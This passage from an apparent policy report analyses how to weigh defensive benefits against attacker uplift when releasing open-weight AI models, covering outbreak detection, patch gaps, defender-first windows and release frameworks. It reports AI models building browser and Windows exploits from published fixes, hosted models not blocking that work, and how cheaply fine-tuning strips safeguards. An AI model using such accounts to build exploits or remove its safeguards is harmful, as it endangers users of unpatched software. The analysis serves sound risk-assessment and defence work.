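An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (May 2026) discussed a planned US system to detect new pathogens within 24 hours. It warned that "generating data is not the same as preventing pandemics" and called for help for public health leaders who have to make decisions from sequencing results without a technical background. A better model does not remove that difficulty, and may add to it by producing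 more alerts for officials to interpret.

Wastewater monitoring works best when officials already know how to respond. In 2025 Los Angeles County declared a hepatitis A outbreak after reported cases and virus levels in wastewater rose. Ordinary surveillance often misses hepatitis A because many infected people do not seek care or get tested (CDC, 2025). The county knew which virus it was looking for, and a vaccine existed. For an unknown virus, officials would have to decide whether the threat was real and what to do about it, possibly before anyone was visibly ill.

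Biosurveillance also has far fewer users than computer security. Millions of organisations need to protect their computers, but only a small number of public bodies and their partners monitor whole populations for disease. For example, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes a project by SecureBio, the company Ginkgo Biosecurity and the CDC. The benefit can still be large, because a single agency can protect millions of people. But open release is less necessary, because a developer could give the model directly to the agencies that need it. Liu and colleagues trained METAGENE-1 on just 32 processors, so agencies could also train their own models.

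Sharing detection models privately would exclude some people, including laboratories in poorer countries and independent researchers who might invent better methods. This is the best argument for publishing such models, and it is a good one when the model gives attackers little help. It is much weaker for a general model that can give someone step-by-step help with dangerous laboratory work.

The models that help attackers are often not the ones that help with detection. METAGENE-1 cannot answer questions in English, and GLM-5.2 was not built to screen a billion wastewater reads. Publishing METAGENE-1 may be worthwhile, but it does not reduce the risk from publishing GLM-5.2, so a reviewer must not count the benefit of one against the risk of the other. A general model can help agencies read the news, but weaker models can already do that, so the extra ability that makes a new general model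 more dangerous in a laboratory would add little to outbreak monitoring. EVEscape and some genomic models are exceptions. The ability that makes them useful to defenders could also help attackers, so the reviewer has to estimate both effects.

Most outbreaks that surveillance detects will be natural. Catching flu or measles earlier could save many lives, but only the chance of detecting and limiting a deliberate or engineered outbreak can lower the estimate of misuse risk.

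### What a week of warning is worth

An invented example shows how much the value of a detection model depends on the response. Suppose someone deliberately releases a virus, and infections quadruple every week. Existing methods raise an alert once 4,000 people have been infected. A new open-weight model would raise it a week earlier, at 1,000 infections. The table gives total infections five weeks after the date of the alert from existing methods.

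| What officials do | Infections with the usual alert | Infections with an alert one week earlier | Infections prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act one week after the alert and stop the spread | 16,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Act one week after the alert, but only slow the spread so that infections double every seven days | 256,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Wait for hospitals to fill, two weeks after the usual alert, then stop the spread | 64,000 | 64,000 | 0 |

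The earlier alert prevents the most infections when officials act promptly and their measures slow the virus without stopping it, because each week of slower growth then makes a large difference. If officials wait until hospitals fill, the alert prevents none.

The option of sequencing more wastewater could also reduce the credit. If the agency needs a certain number of viral reads to raise an alert, it might gain the same week by sequencing four times as much. The release prevents no infections if the agency would have paid for that without the new model, but it could deserve credit for the whole week if the agency could not have afforded the extra sequencing.

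The reviewer also has to estimate how likely officials are to act on sequence data alone. If there is only a one-in-four chance they would do so before patients start arriving in hospital, the expected benefit in the first row falls from 12,000 infections to 3,000. False alarms could lower that chance further, because officials who have closed schools for an outbreak that never came will be slower to close them again.

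## When defenders adopt the tools, and whether attackers move first

A reviewer who credits an open-weight release with preventing harm has to say when that benefit is expected. In computer security, a model that will protect a hospital next year may help criminals this month. Similarly, a week's warning of an outbreak helps only if officials act on it in time.

Before a model's release can protect the hospital, a defender has to start using the model, the software's maker has to ship a fix, and the hospital has to install that fix, and each step adds a delay.

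In an invented example, a developer publishes a model on 1 March. The company behind a patient-records program starts using the model on 1 June, finds a flaw, and ships a fix on 1 August. Hospitals install the fix on 15 September. Criminals found the same flaw without the model and began exploiting it on 1 April, costing hospitals $1 million a month. In the first year after the release, the fix prevents five and a half months of losses, or $5.5 million. A reviewer who assumed that protection began on release day would estimate $11 million.

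The estimate also depends on the period it covers. The release prevents no losses in the first six months but prevents $17.5 million in losses over two years, unless the company would have found the flaw with another tool in the meantime.

Attackers face delays too, but they don't have to wait for a supplier or a customer to act, and they can stop as soon as one exploit works.

### Exploits built from published fixes

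A fix can put people who have not installed it at greater risk. Open-source projects such as Firefox publish changes to their code as they make them, often before the next version reaches users. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it.

Anthropic tested how well its closed models could exploit this gap in Firefox, which it considers close to the best case for defenders. The browser downloads fixes automatically and needs only a restart to apply them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about twelve hours, and Opus 4.8 produced two. The first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the repaired version.

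Keeping source code private offers only limited protection. In the same research, Mythos Preview worked on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, and built eight exploits that gave a restricted account full control of the machine.

Few criminals could use Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that the research group Epoch AI ran with GLM-5.3. The team wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model only the information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to produce an exploit.

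GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In each case it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The team used hosted copies of the model and described the work as a security exercise, and no provider blocked it.

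The $1,000 figure excludes preparation costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from scratch would therefore pay more than $1,000 for a first exploit. Others could pay close to $1,000 once somebody shared a working setup, as ARTEX's developers did.

The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder. The team spent about another $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed, though they do not take this as strong evidence that a better model would fail too. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall. The experiment shows what an attacker could have done, but gives no evidence that anyone did it.

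Even so, it changes how a reviewer should value a fix. Suppose attackers have a 1 per cent chance each week of finding and learning to exploit an unfixed flaw, and a 30 per cent chance each week once they can study the fix. The table shows how likely they are to have a working exploit while an organisation is still exposed.

| Invented example | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
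| Nobody fixes the flaw | 41% | 93% |
| The organisation installs a fix one week after it becomes public | 30% | 30% |
| The organisation installs a fix six weeks after it becomes public | 88% | 88% |

For the slow organisation, the fix more than doubles the danger in the first year and reduces it only slightly over five years. A reviewer who expects an open-weight model to produce thousands of fixes should therefore estimate the effect on slow organisations separately. Publishing a model like GLM-5.3 also raises the 30 per cent for every public fix, including those that defenders found with other tools, and the reviewer should count that increase as part of the attacker uplift.

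Software makers can shorten the gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues needed less than two days to build an exploit. They recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and move fixes from test versions to the public release faster. However, secrecy may not last long. Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public fix, when he knew only roughly what it was about. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, every supplier and volunteer who hears about it early adds some risk, and releasing fixes quickly protects users better than keeping them secret.

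### How fast attackers exploit flaws and organisations install fixes

Statistics on real attacks show attackers getting faster and organisations getting slower.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from a fix to the first exploitation | −1 day | −7 days |
| Median time to install a fix fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of known exploited flaws that organisations fixed fully | 38% | 26% |
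| Share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |

The first row comes from Google's security researchers. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that exploitation began before a fix existed. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, concludes that this now happens routinely (Kutscher, 2026).

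A mean can mislead here because a few early attacks lower it a lot. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before its fix, the mean would be −7 days, although nine of the ten fixes came first. The figure also covers only exploited flaws. Since most flaws never interest attackers, it does not show how soon they reach a typical one.

The other rows come from the telecommunications company Verizon. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that Verizon checked whether more than 13,000 organisations had fixed the flaws that a US government catalogue lists as already used by attackers. Organisations should fix these flaws first. The typical organisation had 11 of them to deal with in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

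The share of flaws repaired fell, but the number repaired may have barely changed, since 38 per cent of 11 flaws in 2024 and 26 per cent of 16 in 2025 both come to about four. This calculation mixes a median with an overall share, so it is only suggestive. But it is consistent with organisations being able to install only a roughly fixed number of repairs, while the rest wait. If so, an open-weight model that doubled the supply of fixes would protect these organisations much less than the number of fixes implies.

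The 43 days and the −7 days measure different flaws from different starting points, so subtracting one from the other to get a gap of 50 days would be a mistake, but the reviewer can use each separately. The 43 days give a reasonable first estimate of how long an ordinary organisation takes to install a fix, while Firefox, with its automatic updates, shows how short the delay can be. The −7 days are somewhat encouraging for defenders' use of AI, because faster installation cannot stop an attack that begins before the fix exists. Only someone who finds the flaw before the attackers do can prevent such an attack, and a capable model helps with finding flaws.

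These figures all describe the baseline. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predate the latest models, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Delays in 2026 could be longer because maintainers now produce many more fixes, or shorter because the danger is more obvious.

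### What slows defenders down

A hospital that wants to use a new open-weight model has to clear several obstacles, most of which trouble attackers less.

| Obstacle | What it delays at a hospital | Do attackers face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Starting to use the model, while managers approve the budget and check the rules on patient data | Rarely |
| Staff | Running the model and judging its findings | Yes, but one skilled person can attack many targets |
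| Hardware | Running a large model in-house | Yes, but they can rent computing power or steal it |
| Testing | Installing a fix that might stop a working system | Hardly at all |
| Legacy systems | Repairing equipment that its maker no longer supports | No, it helps them |
| Liability | Letting a model change code that patients depend on | No |

Cost could become a larger obstacle as models improve. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security think tank, Withers (2025) argues that AI has so far helped defenders on balance. But AI's most powerful abilities increasingly depend on running a model for a long time. Defenders may not be able to afford that for every system they own, while attackers can choose a few. If a thorough search costs $1,000, a company would pay $500,000 to examine all 500 of its programs, while an attacker could examine one for $1,000.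 Sharing the work reduces this disadvantage for common software such as Windows, but not for programs that a hospital wrote itself.

Withers also expects unreliable models to hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose exploit crashes can try again or move on to another victim. But if an automatic repair crashes a hospital's records system, the hospital may have to cancel operations, so it has good reason to test each fix first. Better models could speed up testing by writing the tests, but someone still has to decide whether the fix is safe enough.

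Legal responsibility makes that decision harder. The licences of open-weight models commonly exclude any warranty, so a hospital that relies on a model's repair has no supplier to hold responsible if the repair fails. The manufacturer may also stop supporting a medical device if the hospital changes its software. If nobody can repair a machine, the hospital can at least disconnect it from the rest of the network. A model might help find such machines, and a reviewer can count that as protection without waiting for a fix.

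An organisation's size affects nearly all of these obstacles, so the reviewer needs separate adoption rates for large and small organisations. Suppose a country has 1,000 large organisations and 9,000 small ones, and a year after a release, 80 per cent of the large ones and 10 per cent of the small ones use the model for security. That is 1,700 of 10,000 organisations, or 17 per cent. If the large organisations account for 60 per cent of potential losses, the organisations using the model account for 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52 per cent of those losses. Neither average describes a small clinic, which has a 10 per cent chance of using the model.

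Surveys that ask whether a security team "uses AI" would also overstate the protection, because they count someone who summarises reports with a chatbot the same as someone who finds and repairs flaws. A developer would do better to ask defenders how many fixes produced with the model's help they installed in the past three months.

### Why defenders might still be faster

Saxe, who argues for wide access, expects defenders to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing. Skilled attackers have less reason to change, since their traditional techniques still work. He points out that AI has been able to help with deceptive messages for a few years, yet attackers have not completely transformed their operations with it.

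He wrote this in July 2026, and the attacks that followed are evidence against part of it. ARTEX's developers published their program that month, and by late September South Korean banks were disclosing breaches that involved it. At least some attackers therefore broke in using a new tool less than three months after its release, while a hospital could easily take that long to approve a trial of one.

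Saxe's practical advice has held up better. He wants defenders to use AI to fix the ordinary weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as exposed administrator pages, outdated software and accounts without a second login step. The British authorities later found that standard security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-driven attacks they had seen. But organisations have known for years how to fix these weaknesses. If a lack of knowledge was not what held them back, a model will help only where it makes the fixes as well as explaining them.

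Defenders also outnumber attackers and have more computing power. Their numbers help when many people examine the same open-source library, because one accepted fix is then available to everyone who uses it. Numbers help much less with installing the fix, because each organisation has to do that itself and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't done so yet.

Defenders' control over the code is a better reason for optimism. When a software maker removes a flaw before selling a program, there is no patch gap and no risk that customers will forget to install a fix. Credit for this use can begin on the day the program ships, but it accumulates slowly because organisations keep old software for years. If a hospital replaces a tenth of its software each year, half of it will still predate the change after five years.

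Mozilla makes a related argument about existing code. When people can find flaws that machines miss, the attacker has an advantage, because an attacker can spend months looking for a single flaw. If machines can find all the flaws cheaply, that effort gains the attacker little. The Next Web quotes Mozilla as saying that this "erodes the attacker's long-term advantage". The argument is plausible for a browser with a large security team and automatic updates. But it concerns the long term, so a reviewer who fully accepts it could still expect a release to add harm in its first year.

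### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can try to give defenders a head start on attackers by sharing the model with selected defenders before publishing the weights. The period in between is a defender-first window.

Commey compares this question with an older one in software security, about how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before telling the public. Arora, Telang and Xu modeled this delay mathematically and derived the length that is best for society. If the finder publishes at once, attackers learn about the flaw before the software's maker has a fix. If the finder waits too long, someone else may discover and exploit the flaw while users are unaware of it, and the maker has less reason to hurry.

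In a defender-first window, the selected defenders correspond to the software maker, and attackers who obtain a substitute model correspond to people who rediscover the flaw. The comparison is imperfect because the maker's fix resolves a single flaw, while a released model can keep finding new ones for whoever runs it.

Commey counts a window as successful if the selected defenders put their protection in place before sophisticated attackers get a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. The chance of success is:

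μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the defenders' deployment rate per year and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. As in Commey's model of access, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

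With Commey's illustrative rates, μ is 2.5, so defenders need an average of about five months, and λ is 0.95, so attackers need an average of about 13. For a six-month window:

- 2.5 ÷ 3.45 ≈ 0.725
- 1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.5) ≈ 0.822
- 0.725 × 0.822 ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent.

Commey contrasts this with a window that looks generous on the calendar but achieves little. Defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers take three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts a full year:

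- 0.5 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.111
- 1 − e^(−4.5 × 1) ≈ 0.989
- 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent.

Lengthening this window would barely help, since even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. Other values show what a developer gains from more time and from faster defenders:

| Defenders' rate (μ) | Attackers' rate (λ) | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 weeks | 9% |
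| 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 42% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 6 months | 60% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 6 months | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

Doubling the six-month window raises the chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 80. At these rates, paying engineers to test and ship fixes would help more than another six months of secrecy.

The formula describes a single typical deployment, so the reviewer must also ask how much the selected defenders protect. If they cover half of the systems at risk, a 60 per cent chance of success means that, on average, about 30 per cent of all the systems at risk are protected in time. Commey also leaves out fixes that do not work, defenders who deploy at different speeds, and leaks from people with early access. These omissions make the window look more useful than it is, but the model also ignores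 other defenders who find a substitute during the window, which makes it look less useful.

Nobody has measured μ, and the assumption of a constant rate is especially doubtful over short periods. It gives defenders some chance of finishing on the first day, but finding, testing and shipping a fix always takes a while, so the 9 per cent figure for two weeks is probably too high.

Defenders got a head start twice in 2026. One began on 7 April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had no plan to publish that model's weights, but Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, treats this release as the point when malicious users gained access to a similarly capable model. It reports that Glasswing's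 members had used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

That number covers what defenders found, but the value of the window depends on which patches users had installed by August, and the early count of patches for open-source software was low. The case also shows that a developer cannot control the length of a window alone, because a rival can end it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and one published the weights of such a model in less than three. For planning, a reviewer can use the usual lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, which AISI puts at four to seven months and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts at six to seven.

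Z.ai's own window was much shorter. It gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, as Axios reported on 14 August, and withheld the weights for two weeks. By 18 August it had disclosed only a small part of the findings in its public register, so maintainers probably had little time to fix most of the others before anyone could download the model. A reviewer should not assume that two weeks is enough to protect people, though it may be enough to warn them.

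Early access matters less when defenders adopt a model quickly. Commey also varied how long each side takes to put a model to use after both receive it on the same day. Immediate release with safeguards did better than a defender-first window only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did. A developer who wants to skip the window should therefore have evidence about how quickly defenders can do this.

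### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government is trying to speed up the repair of software flaws. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to collect reports of flaws, rank them and coordinate the fixes. Gold Eagle follows from Executive Order 14409, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, CISA and the Department of Homeland Security. Some suppliers of open-source software also take part.

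Gold Eagle has no power to make anyone fix flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes the collaboration with industry as voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to make repairs. At the launch, the administration had not explained which agency would run the initiative day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A shared list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker, particularly if an AI agent can find a flaw from a rough description.

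In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool for the clearinghouse. Jamison's (2026) *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says the tool is meant to identify duplicate reports and help validate them. That could save overloaded maintainers some time. The White House said organisations were already using Gold Eagle to take in and rank flaws, but McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* notes that it was not open to the public. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some use in helping organisations decide what to fix first.

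Better priorities could matter a great deal if organisations can install only a few important fixes a year. Suppose a hospital has 16 serious flaws and time to fix four, and attackers are about to use two of them. If it chose at random, it would fix an average of 0.5 of the two dangerous flaws (2 × 4/16). With a perfect ranking, it would fix both with no extra work.

The government does not appear to have published any remediation results since Gold Eagle launched, so reviewers have no basis yet for assuming shorter delays. Useful figures would include the median time from a report to a shipped fix, and the share of affected computers that had the fix 30 days later. Any improvement would belong in the baseline, because Gold Eagle operates whether or not a developer publishes a model. It could still increase the credit for a release, because finding a flaw with the model prevents more harm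 if users install the fix after ten days instead of 43.

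## Combining the estimates in a release decision

After estimating what attackers and defenders would gain from a release, a reviewer should compare the two separately for each field of harm, such as cybercrime or biological attacks, and for each date.

### The calculation for one field

Commey gives a formula for this comparison. A release reduces harm in a field if:

defenders' gain × protection weight > (sophisticated attackers' gain × their harm weight) + (opportunistic attackers' gain × their harm weight) + cost of irreversibility

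Each gain is the capability the release adds for a group, after allowing for the chance that the group would have found a substitute anyway. A harm weight is the harm an attacker group causes with one unit of added capability, and the protection weight is the harm defenders prevent with one unit. The two attacker groups need separate weights because a spy agency and a petty criminal do different things with the same tool.

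The cost of irreversibility covers losses that happen only because nobody can withdraw the model, for example if researchers discover in three years that it has a dangerous capability nobody tested for. Commey leaves ordinary misuse out of this cost because the attackers' terms already include it. Hosted models can also cause one-off losses, for example if the company fails or someone steals the weights, so a reviewer should enter only the difference between the losses from open release and those from hosting.

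The example below uses Commey's illustrative figures for the gains to defenders (0.47) and sophisticated attackers (0.43) one year after the decision. The other values are invented: a gain of 0.50 for opportunistic attackers, a penalty of 0.20 for irreversibility, and a value of 1 for both harm weights.

- Total harm: 0.43 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.13
- Protection weight needed to break even: 1.13 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.4

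Defenders gain slightly more capability than sophisticated attackers do, but that alone does not justify release. If a unit of capability lets attackers do $1 million of damage to hospitals, the same unit has to let defenders prevent about $2.4 million.

That figure assumes every defender who gains the capability turns it into working protection. If only 40 per cent do, their effective gain is 0.47 × 0.4 = 0.188, and each unit that defenders deploy has to prevent 1.13 ÷ 0.188 ≈ 6 times the harm that a unit causes in attackers' hands. Commey includes deployment in the protection weight, but deployment is easier to check as a separate number.

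| Change to the example | Break-even if all defenders deploy | Break-even if 40% deploy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Sophisticated attackers already have a substitute | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Opportunistic attackers do a fifth as much harm per unit | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Irreversibility costs nothing | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Half of the defenders already have an equally good hosted model | 4.8 | 12.0 |

In the second row, state agencies gain nothing from the release, but defenders still have to prevent 1.5 times as much harm per unit as opportunistic attackers cause. So the common argument that states will get the capability anyway cannot justify a release by itself.

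Nobody has measured these weights, so the reviewer should compare the break-even figure with a plausible range. A high protection weight is believable for a browser like Firefox, where one fix protects everyone who updates. It is less believable for a hospital's in-house software, or for outbreak warnings that officials may not act on. If the evidence supports a weight between 1 and 4 and the break-even figure is 6, the release adds harm even at a weight of 4.

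If the plausible range runs from 3 to 10, the reviewer cannot decide from the calculation alone. Waiting or widening access in stages is then usually safer, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. But defenders who lack the model cannot use it to repair anything in the meantime, and the reviewer should estimate the harm from that delay.

### How four release policies compare

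A developer has more choices than publishing the weights or keeping them private. Commey compares four policies: controlled access through a hosted service, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate release with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. The comparison uses a fuller model than the formula above. It adds up harm over time, gives disproportionate weight to a large attacker advantage, and counts benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy and competition.

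Commey scored each policy at one set of baseline values, where a higher score is better. Commey then varied thirteen inputs together in 2,048 settings, recorded which policy scored highest in each, and repeated this with wider input ranges.

| Policy | Score at the baseline | Ranks first, original ranges | Ranks first, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
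| Defender-first window, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Open weights with safeguards rank first most often, although the defender-first window narrowly beats them at the baseline. The best window at the baseline is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

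Open release with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6 per cent of the settings Commey tested. That share is not the probability that it is the best policy, because Commey spread the settings evenly over ranges chosen by judgement, and nobody knows how likely each setting is. Suppose a release is worthwhile whenever a harm weight is below 2. An analyst who tests values evenly from 0 to 4 will find release worthwhile in half of the settings, while one who tests values from 0 to 10 will find it worthwhile in a fifth, even though both know the same facts.

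Commey's results shift in the same way. Controlled access comes first in 7.7 per cent of settings with narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with wide ones. The lead of safeguarded open weights over controlled access shrinks from 25 percentage points to about one. The defender-first window comes first in 642 settings, but 118 of those wins are very small, at less than 0.01 points.

The settings are more useful for showing which inputs a reviewer should try hardest to measure:

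| Input, from its lowest quarter to its highest | How often controlled access ranks first |
|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% → 38.2% |
| Benefits of openness | 31.5% → 6.5% |
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes | 25.3% → 12.9% |

Opportunistic misuse matters most of these three, but one of Commey's assumptions about it looks doubtful. Commey assumes that default safeguards such as refusals deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse at the baseline, and at least 30 per cent throughout the original ranges. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that removing safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

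An opportunistic attacker does not need to do that work, because a more skilled person can publish the altered copy. The safeguards then deter only people who don't look for that copy. They may still be a fair share of opportunistic attackers, but a reviewer should have evidence from earlier releases before assuming that the share is 62 per cent, or even 30.

Because the scores count benefits such as competition, a policy can also rank first while increasing harm. Commey's ranking can therefore inform the decision whether to release a model, but a developer should not cite it as evidence that a release lowers risk.

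### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai published a procedure that relies on judgement instead of a formula. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, weigh three sources of exposure against society's ability to cope:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who can oversee them.
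- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with a downloaded jailbreak to groups with a developer's resources.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the risk threshold when the three sources of exposure together exceed what society can absorb. The developer places each model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can publish a green model in full, but should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one.

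The sources of exposure correspond roughly to the attackers' side of Commey's formula, and resilience to the defenders' side. Tse and colleagues are stricter than Commey about capability because they want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. But they recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four factors and give no weights, so two reviewers with the same evidence could put a model in different zones, and there would be no calculation to check.

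Defensive use appears twice in the framework. Tse and colleagues list it among the benefits of openness, which a developer weighs against the added risk. They also say that open release can strengthen resilience, which raises the amount of risk society can absorb. A developer could therefore count the same repaired hospital software once to move a model from yellow to green, and again to argue that the benefits justify publishing it. The framework has no rule against this, so a reviewer who uses it should count defensive use only under resilience.

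Resilience also differs from place to place. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another. Nobody can publish weights only in well-defended countries, so the reviewer needs an estimate for the places with the weakest defences as well as for the developer's own country.

Tse and colleagues say that openness lowers net risk only if defences spread faster than open-weight models improve and reach attackers. They cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but its two-week delay probably left maintainers too little time to fix most of the flaws Z.ai had found. Z.ai also helped write the framework, so the praise for this release is weak evidence.

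DeepSeek published its own policy in December. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company compares each model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models overall, separately for each area of risk. The company can publish a model that falls below the strongest open-weight model, but one that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis and approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading models overall in some area, the company must document a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights.

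An internal ethics committee gives the approval. Its members come from teams such as management, security, law and product, and it invites outside experts when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The policy's current status is unclear, because 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day after it went up.

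These tiers are easier to check than a holistic judgement, but they depend on what other companies have published. If a rival releases a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model could drop to the lowest tier without becoming any safer. The rival's release would lower the marginal risk of DeepSeek's model but could raise total risk. A reviewer should therefore report both marginal and total risk.

### Five common errors

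A developer might cite the hundreds of flaws that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview, a closed model, as evidence for openly releasing a different model. To catch this error, the reviewer can list the model that produced each claimed benefit and the date its weights became public. If the weights have not been released, the benefit belongs in the baseline.

A marginal risk assessment can count the same defence twice. Suppose attacks would cost $100 million without a release and $120 million with it, so the marginal risk is $20 million. Before the release, selected defenders use a hosted version of the model to make repairs that cut both figures by 10 per cent, to $90 million and $108 million. The marginal risk is now $18 million. A reviewer who then subtracts the $10 million fall in the baseline as a defensive benefit will report $8 million, even though the $18 million already accounts for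 the repairs. Listing each repair once, with its installation date, prevents this error.

**Treating capability as protection.** Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the July intrusion that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, The Next Web reports, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both men could be right about different defenders. A security company can send a new detection rule to all its customers in an hour, while a clinic without security staff gains nothing from another company's investigation. The reviewer should ask how many systems have the fix or the detection rule, which test scores and counts of flaws do not show.

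Adding up estimates from different fields can hide an increased risk in one of them. For example, if a release prevents $30 million of cybercrime and adds $20 million of expected harm from biological misuse, the total is a net saving of $10 million. A reader can detect this problem by asking for the result in each field. If the developer can supply only a total, the assessment is not fit to support a release.

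**Ignoring dates.** The break-even figure and the share of defenders who have protection in place both change over time. The table below uses Commey's gains at three dates and keeps the example's values for opportunistic attackers and irreversibility. The deployment shares are invented.

| Time after release | Break-even if all defenders deploy | Share who have deployed | Break-even at that share |
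|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1 | 10% | 21 |
| 1 year | 2.4 | 40% | 6.0 |
| 2 years | 3.7 | 70% | 5.3 |

The second column rises because, without the release, defenders would increasingly have found substitutes, while opportunistic attackers would not. The last column falls because deployment increases. Combining the first-year gains with the deployment expected after two years would give a break-even figure of 2.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 3.4, which is too low for either date. Putting a date beside every number makes this mistake easy to see.

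### What a release memorandum should contain

A release memorandum records the decision and the reasons for it, so that an outsider can check the calculation and see later which assumptions failed. Commey wants it to cover the date the forecast is for, the groups affected, each group's chance of access with and without the release, the evidence for the weights, and the events that would reopen the decision. To catch the errors above, it also needs entries for deployment and for each field of harm. A full memorandum would contain:

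1. **The model and the kind of release**, including the exact version tested and any period of early access.
2. **The attackers and defenders considered**, with their skills, money, equipment and time.
3. **The baseline**, with the substitutes each group could get for each task, and when.
4. **What attackers gain**, measured after testers have removed the refusals and fine-tuned the model for harmful tasks.
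5. **What defenders gain**, with separate figures for those who already have a hosted model that will do the work.
6. **Protection in place**, meaning installed fixes and working procedures at each date.
7. **Harm and protection weights**, with low and high values and the evidence for each.
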